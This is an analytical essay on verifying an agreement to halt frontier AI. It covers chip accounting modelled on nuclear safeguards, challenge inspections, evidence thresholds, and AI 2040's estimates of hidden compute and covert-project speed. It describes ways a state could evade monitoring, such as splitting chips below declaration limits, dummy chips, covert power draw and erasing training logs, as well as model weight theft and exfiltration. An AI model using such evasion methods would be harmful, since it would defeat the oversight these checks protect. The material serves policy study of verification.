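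Nuclear equipment also has civilian uses. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different arrangement, bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and dust on a wall can reveal enrichment from years earlier. A chip that has been used to train a forbidden model, however, is physically the same as one that has been used to answer customers' questions.

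A covert training run needs to be detected before the model can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transmit in 27 minutes. Daley says that detecting a run once copying is possible provides "information, not a warning". Finding the site late still has some value, because running many copies takes a lot of chips, but nobody can be sure of recovering the model.

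A reasonable guess is that outsiders would find a large, newly built AI site about as fast as they found nuclear plants, and then need longer to establish its purpose. If the project is inside a known commercial data centre, the time it took to detect biological weapons programmes is a better guide.

### How nuclear accounting works

Nuclear inspectors begin with the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235).

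The choice of number depends partly on money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA also used 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense.

Inspectors must also find a diversion before the state can use the material. The IAEA estimates how long it takes to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else:

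- plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal: 7–10 days
- their pure compounds: 1–3 weeks
- plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel: 1–3 months
- low enriched uranium: 3–12 months

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match these conversion times. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. A month is too long for material in metal form. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the agency no longer applies its detection goals everywhere.

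The central calculation compares the books with what is there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the result is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year would have a standard error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could catch a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, if the loss were at least about 3.3 times the error, or 33 significant quantities. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

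None of this helps with an undeclared plant. After Iraq, the IAEA set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must report on activities such as uranium mining and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

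The agency plans its search by working out every technically plausible series of steps a state could take to obtain one significant quantity, without judging whether the state intends to. This is close to a bottom-up model of a covert AI project.

### A significant quantity of chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can be counted. The IAEA counts fuel rods in the same way. When inspectors count items instead of weighing material, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation.

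An owner can still replace a missing item with a dummy, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with servers. Random tests are good at catching this. If an owner has replaced 1% of the chips at a site, switching on 300 of the site's chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, however large the site is. Taking 20,000 chips from 20 sites with 100,000 each would mean replacing 1% at every site, and the chance that all 20 would pass this test is almost zero.

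Inspectors also have to check how the chips are used, because an owner can misuse them for three months and then return them to legitimate use. Estimates of use have a margin of error too. If power readings let inspectors estimate the computing done at a site with 500,000 H100e to within 5%, the margin equals the work of 25,000 chips, more than the invented project has. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of the world's compute could fall within the error of such sensors.

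Baker and colleagues don't define a significant quantity of chips, because a precise figure would imply that somebody knows which amount is dangerous. An analyst can only choose a training run and a deadline, then work out how many chips that would take. The invented project's training run would take one year on 40,000 H100e or two years on 20,000 H100e, with nothing left for experiments. The IAEA sets quantity and timeliness separately, but for chips the quantity depends on the time allowed.

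The number of chips needed also falls over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. The significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, has stayed the same for decades because physics does not change. The table shows how many chips would be needed to match the original run within a year if the operations required fall each year by a factor of three (the historical trend) or 1.5 (a guess at the rate if an agreement slowed research).

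| Years from now | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| 1 | 13,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 160 | 5,300 |

If inspections had to rise in proportion, as Moore expects for plutonium, the workload would grow 27-fold in three years on the historical trend. An agreement would need a fixed schedule for revising its limits, or a technical body with the power to change them.

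An AI equivalent of the conversion times would depend on what the violator already has. A stolen frontier model is like plutonium metal, since only days of work may remain. Chips without a model are like low enriched uranium, and a published but weaker model falls somewhere between the two.

The cost looks manageable at present. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost a similar amount to the IAEA's nuclear inspections or less, where "similar" means less than ten times as much. It also suggests making owners wait before they destroy old chips, presumably so that inspectors can confirm the chips are scrap.

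### The race between hiding and finding

Methods of concealment and detection both improve, and Allison and Herzog model the contest between them for secret nuclear programmes. They give concealment 20 points on an arbitrary scale and detection 50. Concealment, which includes 3D printing and AI that can stand in for scarce experts, grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis, and gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. The chance of catching a programme depends on the gap, which is concealment minus detection:

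Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection never falls below 10%, because a leak or a lucky find is always possible. States begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. In a variant, that rate rises up to fourfold once concealment is far enough ahead of detection to tempt other states. Allison and Herzog also test a crash effort that adds 12, 10 and 10 points to detection in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

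| Concealment doubles every | Usual upgrades | Crash effort | Usual upgrades, more states tempted | Crash effort, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investing early in detection works well when concealment improves at a slow or moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they would put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

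The formula is so steep that the result depends almost entirely on when the detection and concealment curves cross. Detection has a 98% chance of success when it is 10 points ahead and a 12% chance when it is 10 points behind. With the usual upgrades, the curves cross after 6.3 years in the slow case and 1.1 years in the fast one, and risk then accumulates at a nearly constant rate. The excellent result for the crash effort in the slow case is partly due to the ten-year limit, because concealment would overtake detection about four months after that limit unless governments upgraded again. The paper states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest case. This looks wrong, because the paper's equations give a reduction of about 6%.

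The model provides little information about covert AI projects. It treats AI as a tool for building bombs, and Allison and Herzog offer it as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is equivalent to a doubling every 7.6 months. That resembles the bottom row of the table, but nobody knows how many points of concealment a more efficient algorithm is worth. The difference in timing does seem to carry over, since companies improve algorithms continuously for commercial reasons, while governments upgrade inspections when something has gone wrong.

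### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

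Neither number came from seismology. Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and a visit to a real test site always produced proof. If one tremor was a test, three random visits would have a 15% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 35% chance. If five were tests, the chances of catching at least one would be 60% and 92%. A scientist can calculate these odds, but whether a 40% chance of missing all five tests is acceptable depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much the host minds foreign visitors.

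Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban used the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same argument over AI, about how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Anybody who wants to stop an agreement can present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

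He also describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see, leaving more uncertainty. Domestic opponents point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis may not help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in chip records can also reveal how fast a laboratory works and which sites serve the military.

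To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected state check what they collected. He also recommends joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though an AI version would have to work much faster.

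### Asking to look inside

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspect site, declared or not, at another state's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest version. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host has no right to refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and can keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Under the test-ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its own council vote for it.

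No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may fear retaliatory requests or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection. When the agency asked to carry out special inspections at two North Korean sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

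A delay of 108 hours would hinder inspectors less in finding AI hardware than in learning how it was used. Removing the invented project's roughly 2,500 servers in four and a half days would take a large crew and many trucks, presumably under satellite observation, and the transformers and chillers would remain. Erasing the training records, however, would take only minutes. A challenge inspection could therefore show that a building was a data center, but inspectors might never learn what it had been computing.

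### How much evidence is enough

A government should act on a suspicion when the expected loss from ignoring a real project is higher than the expected loss from acting on a false alarm. If ignoring a real project causes a loss of b and acting on a false alarm causes a loss of c, acting is justified when the probability of a real project is above c/(c + b). The ratios below are invented.

| Response | c : b | Probability needed |
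|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Impose sanctions | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Bomb the building | 9 : 1 | 90% |

In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability of a covert project from 5% to 24%, and a second, independent alarm raised it to 65%. A 24% probability would justify asking for an inspection and a 65% probability would justify sanctions, but neither would justify an attack.

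The reply to an inspection request is evidence too. Suppose a guilty host refuses 80% of the time and an innocent one, with its own secrets to protect, 30% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of a covert project from the 24% to 46%. Agreement would lower it to 8%, and if inspectors with a 70% chance of finding a real project then found nothing, it would fall to about 3%. Much of the value of a right to inspect comes from making innocent refusals rarer, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

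The thresholds depend on what a government believes about AI. If it thinks that missing a rival's superintelligence would be three times as bad as bombing a data center with no covert project, its threshold for an attack falls to a 25% probability that the project exists. A single alarm raises that probability to 24%, almost enough to justify an attack, yet about three in four attacks made at 24% would hit a site with no project.

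Governments also have to decide what evidence to show. The best evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing it can cut off the source or get the informant killed. If a government withholds it, other states have to judge the case on weaker evidence. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board American satellite images of North Korea. It might not have done so with an agent's report. A government can also give inspectors an address without explaining why, but if only 20 people know what happens there, the host can infer from the visit that one of them has probably talked.

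The alternative is to wait for a second source that the government can reveal, but waiting leaves less time to respond. For a project that starts from a stolen model and needs two years, the five independent channels gave a 38% chance of discovery with a year left to respond. Spending six months finding evidence the government could publish would reduce that chance to 21%.

### Watching and sabotage without a treaty

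A state may not need to convince anybody else before acting on its suspicions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project, through anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep those relations stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and some transparency about what the data centers do.

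The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot observe each other's AI work reliably enough. A state cannot stop a project it fails to detect, and it may attack over one that doesn't exist.

The historical record supports much of this objection. Sabotage has to come after a project becomes threatening and before it succeeds, so the watcher needs to know how far the work has progressed as well as where it is. American analysts badly misjudged the progress of the Soviet bomb, even though they knew the project existed. Satellites would help even less in judging the progress of an AI model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects among open-ended problems with no purely technical solution.

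However, deterrence does not require certainty. A government planning a secret project has to consider that its rival may have an agent inside. The rival could also act on weaker evidence, because a cyberattack that slows a training run does much less harm than a bombing if the suspicion is false. This argument is most convincing for the gigawatt sites that hold most of the world's compute, which are easy to find and hard to defend, and much less convincing for a hidden project with 20,000 chips. The threat of sabotage also gives states a new reason to hide or bury their data centers, which would make observation even harder.

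### MIRI's draft agreement and the charge that China would cheat

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any set of chips above the registration limit of 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

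Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit leaves a wide margin today. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms kept improving, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink to a third each year. On that trend, it would fall from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip after three years. Baker and colleagues' conversion puts that at two high-end gaming cards, and no government could inspect every gaming computer. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

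For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Compliance would be checked through intelligence services, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that remain legal, since such methods would suggest forbidden research.

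MIRI says the agreement does not depend on trust, in answer to the common objection that China would sign and then cheat. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips. They therefore reject voluntary registration and want governments to search for existing chips with supply records, power data, challenge inspections and intelligence. Both countries would keep their own means of checking compliance. If they found a violation, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the destruction of the violator's AI infrastructure. MIRI thinks that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and carry out such threats.

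This is a good answer to the claim that verification needs an honest partner. It is a weaker answer to the question of how much cheating would go unnoticed. A rough guess from within MIRI is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as chips wear out. Even 10,000 H100e could complete 10^24 operations in three days, so chip controls alone could not enforce the training limit against a state that had kept that many. The controls would still slow a much larger project, because the same chips would need four years for the invented project's training run, with no capacity left for experiments. Better algorithms would shorten those four years, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the research ban works. That ban is the part with the fewest precedents and the least developed verification methods.

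Inspections also do nothing against a state that breaks the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues accept that such a state could move quickly because the draft lets existing chips remain in use, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They concede that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

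## The AI 2040 estimate: how much could be hidden, and what it could achieve

The guess from within MIRI, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, covers only how much a state could hide. The danger from those chips depends on how fast a project can advance with them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, comes with a model of both.

*AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors call this course Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, five of them put the chance that it happens at between 3% and 15%. The estimates of hidden compute apply to the agreement in Plan A.

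### What the scenario assumes

In AI 2040, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. At the start of that year, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and developers use roughly half of them for AI research and development. The 2026 stock is 20 million, so it would have to double about every nine months to reach 200 million by then.

All new training stops for the first year, while existing models keep running. Each side fits devices to the other's data centers to check that nobody is training models there. Research restarts in 2030, in monitored buildings and almost entirely in public. Regulators then hold back better algorithms and let computing power grow, because a government can switch off a data center but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

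Inspectors spend the first year counting chips. As Hamamoto describes it, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their holdings first. By the end of the year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e, has accounted for its holdings. The invented project's 20,000 H100e are about seven times that limit. A state hiding 500,000 H100e would have to split them among about 180 seemingly unconnected owners to keep each one below the limit, and the sellers' records would still list those owners as customers.

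Inspectors cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. They then find half of this untraced compute using satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. Finding half seems reasonable if nobody disguised the buildings, since inspectors could visit any candidate, but a state programme would choose its buildings to avoid detection by satellite.

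### How many chips a Chinese programme could keep

In the comments under the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, a reader quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both its effort and American enforcement are competent. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, and a reply from the scenario's side adds that this figure does not yet allow for detection.

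Because of the word "unambiguous", a programme could count as successful in this estimate even if American intelligence had several weak alarms about it. By the reasoning in the previous section, such alarms might justify asking for an inspection but not sanctions or an attack.

The published figures look less consistent than they are because they measure different things. The table converts them using two totals. One is 200 million H100e, the stock at the start of 2029. The other is 280 million H100e, the total implied by the declaration limit if 2,800 H100e are 0.001% of that total.

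| Figure | Of 200 million H100e | Of 280 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range, 0.1% | 200,000 | 280,000 |
| Top of the range, 1.4% | 2.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Median before detection, 1.5 million | 0.75% | 0.54% |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch, 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| Sales that lead nowhere, 1% | 2 million | 2.8 million |
| The same after the satellite search, 0.5% | 1 million | 1.4 million |
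| Hidden share according to Astral Codex Ten, 1.5% | 3 million | 4.2 million |

The median is high for its range. Estimates like this are usually symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint between 0.1% and 1.4% is 0.37%. That is about 750,000 of 200 million H100e, or just over a million with the larger total. The remaining difference between the midpoint and the median could come from a lopsided distribution or a later start date with a still larger total.

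The figure of 500,000 H100e comes from a branch of the scenario in which a covert project goes ahead. It is a third of the median, so the project in that branch is fairly small by the model's standard. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the scenario, writes that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That leaves 1.5% missing, which is slightly above the top of the model's range. Readers who know the estimate only from his summary will therefore mistake something close to the model's bad case for its central estimate.

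In this scenario, a head start of one year covers most of the chips that exist. If the stock doubles every nine months, it grows from about 80 million to 200 million H100e during 2028, so three-fifths of all compute would be less than a year old when the agreement begins. The median of 1.5 million H100e would be a little over 1% of that year's additions.

A Chinese programme could draw on smuggled chips that can't be traced past the smuggler and on working chips that their owners had written off as scrap. It could also use the two sources that are hardest to audit, undeclared output from Chinese factories and stockpiles from before the agreement. China now has about a tenth of the world's compute. If it still had a tenth in 2029, or 20 million H100e, it would have to leave about one chip in 13 undeclared to reach the median estimate.

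### A comparison with today's smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of the world's stock. That is more than twice the top of the AI 2040 range, and it excludes chips China bought legally or made itself. The AI 2040 estimate could still be right, for several reasons.

As the world's stock of compute grows, the chips already smuggled become a smaller share of it. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025 would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million, even if every chip still worked. But smuggling can grow too. If smugglers kept supplying 3% of the world's compute, they would have delivered 6 million H100e by 2029, four times the model's median.

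Inspectors may also be able to find some of the smuggled chips. Most buyers probably want to run a business with them, and their data centers have power connections, staff and customers. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could declare these chips without giving up much, and the amnesty would give their owners a reason to come forward. If inspectors found half of a 3% share, 1.5% would remain, which is about the top of the range. If they found three-quarters, 0.75% would remain, which is the median when the total is 200 million. In that case, the median could be right even if American enforcement stayed as weak as it was through 2025.

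Some evidence counts against so high a rate. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied restricted chips bundled into large Chinese contracts and found that most of the buying institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry. A government can tell such buyers what to declare. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price implied by the Super Micro case, that sum would have bought about 740 H100e, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The shipments that outsiders can document individually are therefore a tiny part of the estimated flow.

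The estimate also depends on competent American enforcement in the years before the agreement, and the recent record is mixed. In June 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticized Commerce Department guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (FDD 2026). The guidance let firms that had bought controlled hardware without a license keep operating it until further notice. It did not require chip makers to run new checks on their customers, although orders from Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year. The November 2026 rule closed part of this gap by restricting remote use of such chips.

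On this evidence, the upper half of the range looks more likely than the lower half. The bottom figure, 0.1%, is about 200,000 H100e, less than a third of what smugglers had probably brought into China three years before the agreement. A competent state programme with a year's notice and its own chip factories should be able to hide more than that.

### Finding the project once it runs

In the scenario, after the first count, inspectors keep visiting, intelligence services keep searching, and the amnesty stays open. Replying to a critic, a member of the scenario's team said that a covert project of this size would very likely be found even without new technology, but that they were less sure of this.

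Its size would help searchers, because a larger power load is harder to hide. On the power figures given earlier, 500,000 H100e would draw about 260 megawatts with Google's expected 2028 chips, or 1.3 gigawatts with Huawei's 2026 chips. The median of 1.5 million would draw three times as much. Even 260 megawatts is about nine times the 28 megawatts that the invented project would draw.

A large hydroelectric dam would be one of the better places to draw power covertly, for the same reasons as any existing power station. China's Three Gorges Dam has a capacity of 22.5 gigawatts, so 260 megawatts would be just over 1% of it. A dam's output also changes with the flow of the river, so missing electricity would be harder to notice than at a coal plant with known fuel deliveries.

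AI 2040 places more hope in "AI silver bullet" technologies, meaning reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect private records and report only whether they contain a violation. In the scenario, these are why both sides are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The follow-up post, a list of further work by AI Futures Project staff, recommends speeding up the development of both, if developers work openly enough that no single company or government can capture the technologies.

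No reliable lie detector exists yet, and even one that worked would help only if a government let foreigners question the officials who would know about a covert project. An innocent government might also refuse, because those officials know its other secrets. The scenario's final level of confidence therefore depends on future technology, but its estimate of the chips diverted at the start does not.

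### How compute limits research speed

The second half of the model covers how much less compute would slow an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute for research and development, the explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This assumes that compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs is cut in the same proportion.

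The derivation measures an AI's capability by its effective training compute, E. This is the total computation that has gone into it, with each operation weighted by the quality of the software in use at the time. If T is the amount of computation per year and S the efficiency of the software, then:

Growth in E per year = T × S

Relative speed of progress, r = T × S / E

In this model, a better algorithm helps only the computation that comes after it. Other models multiply all past computation by today's software efficiency, so a new algorithm improves even training runs that finished years ago. They therefore understate the harm from a cut in compute.

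When T falls tenfold, r also falls tenfold at first. It then recovers, because E now grows more slowly than the software improves. If the hardware stays constant, r settles at the rate of software improvement. That rate depends on research effort and on how hard improvements are to find. Research effort also falls when compute is scarce, but by less than tenfold, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

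Let n be the factor by which research effort falls, and β a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The overall slowdown N is then:

N = (n × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

The slowdown is about n if β is close to zero, and close to the full factor of ten if β is very large. For example, the invented values n = 3.6 and β = 1 give a slowdown of √36, or 6. The smaller project slows down by more than its research effort falls because it has to make up for missing hardware. To reach the same capability in this example, its software must be 10/6, or about 1.7, times as efficient as the larger project's, so it has to work through more of the hard ideas.

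Simulations with the central inputs gave similar results, between 5.2 and 6, depending on when the cut came. A cut two years before AI could take over the coding reduced the median to about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current speed of software progress, which nobody has measured well. Another important input, the effect of experiment compute on research effort, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the model behind the simulations, warns readers not to trust this or any other model completely.

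### What the hidden chips could achieve

In the scenario's version of an open race, it takes about a year to get from AI that automates coding to superintelligence. Multiplying that year by the slowdown gives a rough time for a covert project that starts from the same point. Calculating the slowdown requires a project to compare against. The world's research compute at the start of 2029 totals about 100 million H100e, but the slowdown formula describes a single developer, so the table also assumes, for illustration, a leading developer with a fifth of that total.

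| Hidden compute | Years, against a leader with 20 million H100e | Years, against all 100 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e (the scenario's branch) | 18 (7–28) | 62 (18–120) |
| 1.5 million H100e (the median) | 7.5 (4–10) | 26 (10–44) |
| 3 million H100e (1.5% of the total) | 4 (3–6) | 15 (7–24) |

The figures in brackets use the ends of the 80% interval. The formula describes one developer, so the column for the leader probably fits better. The leader would have more chips by 2030, when the race reaches this stage. If its compute grew 2.5-fold by then, in line with the whole stock, every figure would roughly double.

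Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the team's calculation, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. The corresponding case in the table, with 3 million H100e, takes 15 years on one comparison and 4 on the other, or about 9 after allowing for growth. A decade is therefore compatible with the published slowdown, but it is not a cautious figure for a project of that size.

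The extrapolation is shaky. The model estimates the effect of a tenfold cut in compute, but the branch's gap is 40-fold or 200-fold. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold cut means applying the slowdown twice, so a sixfold slowdown becomes 36-fold and the interval of 3.5 to 8 becomes 12 to 64. The upper end of the interval is then more than five times the lower end, up from 2.3 times. This also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way over the whole range, and the derivation's author accepts that this might not hold today even over a single factor of ten.

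Comparing the AI 2040 model with Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace shows how much this matters. For a tenfold cut in compute, which is within the tested range, Gan's assumption gives a 3.2-fold slowdown. This is slightly below the interval and differs from the model's estimate by less than a factor of two. For a 200-fold cut, which is outside the tested range, Gan's assumption gives a 14-fold slowdown and the AI 2040 model gives a 62-fold one, a difference of more than a factor of four.

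The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A covert project might concentrate on the few experiments that matter most and waste less than a rich laboratory. But some methods show their value only in runs too large for it to carry out. The formula also treats AI development as one continuous training run. A real project may have to restart training from scratch when it changes the design of its model, which is the biggest setback for projects with few chips.

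### Leaked algorithms, stolen weights and distillation

So far we have assumed that the covert project must find every improvement itself. Under Plan A it would not have to, because nearly all legal research is public. If it could use each published algorithm immediately, its software would improve as fast as everyone else's. Its shortage of chips would then leave it a fixed time behind instead of permanently slowing its progress.

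In the equations above, the delay is the time software needs to improve by the same factor as the gap in compute. With a 40-fold gap and software that improves tenfold a year, about the current pace according to the derivation, the covert project could do after 1.6 years what a developer with 20 million H100e can do today. The delay would be 3.4 years if software improved threefold a year, the trend cited earlier, and nine years if regulation held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year.

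This explains why Plan A restrains algorithms and lets compute grow. A covert project can copy a published method, but it can't copy a data center. Hamamoto puts the scenario's total for 2034 at 60 billion H100e, so 500,000 would be less than a thousandth of 1% of it. The AI Futures Project also suggests rewarding research on algorithms that work well only at a very large scale, which would help legal developers but be of little use to covert ones.

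Stealing a model's weights gives the thief its full capability immediately, but not the means to improve it quickly. In the formula for r, theft raises E while T stays small, so relative progress after the theft is slow. The danger depends on how capable the stolen model is. In 2030 it would be well short of the best human experts, but by 2035 the legal models match those experts in every field, and a thief would have only the last step left to make.

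AI 2040 assumes that governments become confident in their protection against weight theft early enough to resume scaling in January 2030. It says that the date could slip without harming the plan, but that the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing whether theft is still possible. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centers would have so little outgoing bandwidth that sending the weights out would take decades. For a 2-terabyte model and 20 years, that means about 25 kilobits, or roughly 500 words of plain text, per second. A site that serves millions of users sends out much more, so either the models would have to be far larger than 2 terabytes, or guards and software would have to check what leaves.

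Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Plan A makes capable models available to everyone, so a covert project could buy answers through ordinary accounts, without a break-in, and train on them. Distillation should bring the project closer to the best legal models but is less likely to take it past them. The scenario includes measures against distillation, and the follow-up post calls for better ways to limit how much a model can gain from it.

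Since AI 2040 was released, its authors have also proposed starting with regulation inside the United States. Hamamoto summarises their argument that slowing American laboratories would slow China too, because there would be fewer strong models to distill and fewer advanced algorithms to leak. A covert project would likewise have less to copy if the public frontier advanced more slowly.

### The objection from efficient algorithms

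One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that limits on large data centers cannot prevent disaster by themselves. In the reader's view, researchers who are free to discuss their work will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and they will publish it. The reader therefore rejects Plan A's public research and would restrict the spread of AI research, as governments already do with research on nuclear weapons and parts of radar technology.

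Another reader calculates that if a human brain performs about one petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations), 1.5 million H100e equal at least 1.5 million brains. A covert project with the right algorithm would then have far more hardware than it needed. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, so the comparison is rough, but even if each brain required a thousand times as much computing power, the hardware would be enough for 1,500 brains.

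A defender of the scenario replied that this favours its design, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. That is a good reason to hold algorithms back, but it does not address the worry that one discovery could make 500,000 H100e sufficient, however many chips the legal developers have.

The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other could help, but would also make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. It was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another participant warned that if research were kept secret but the two governments could inspect each other's laboratories, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

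Regulators' ability to restrain algorithms at all is also disputed. One critic imagines an agency of 200 people trying to decide whether a harmless-looking paper from India has made models more capable, while companies elsewhere already copy it. He doubts such a system could slow progress more than twofold. If he is right and the current pace is tenfold a year, software would still improve about threefold a year, and the delay in the earlier example would be a little over three years instead of nine.

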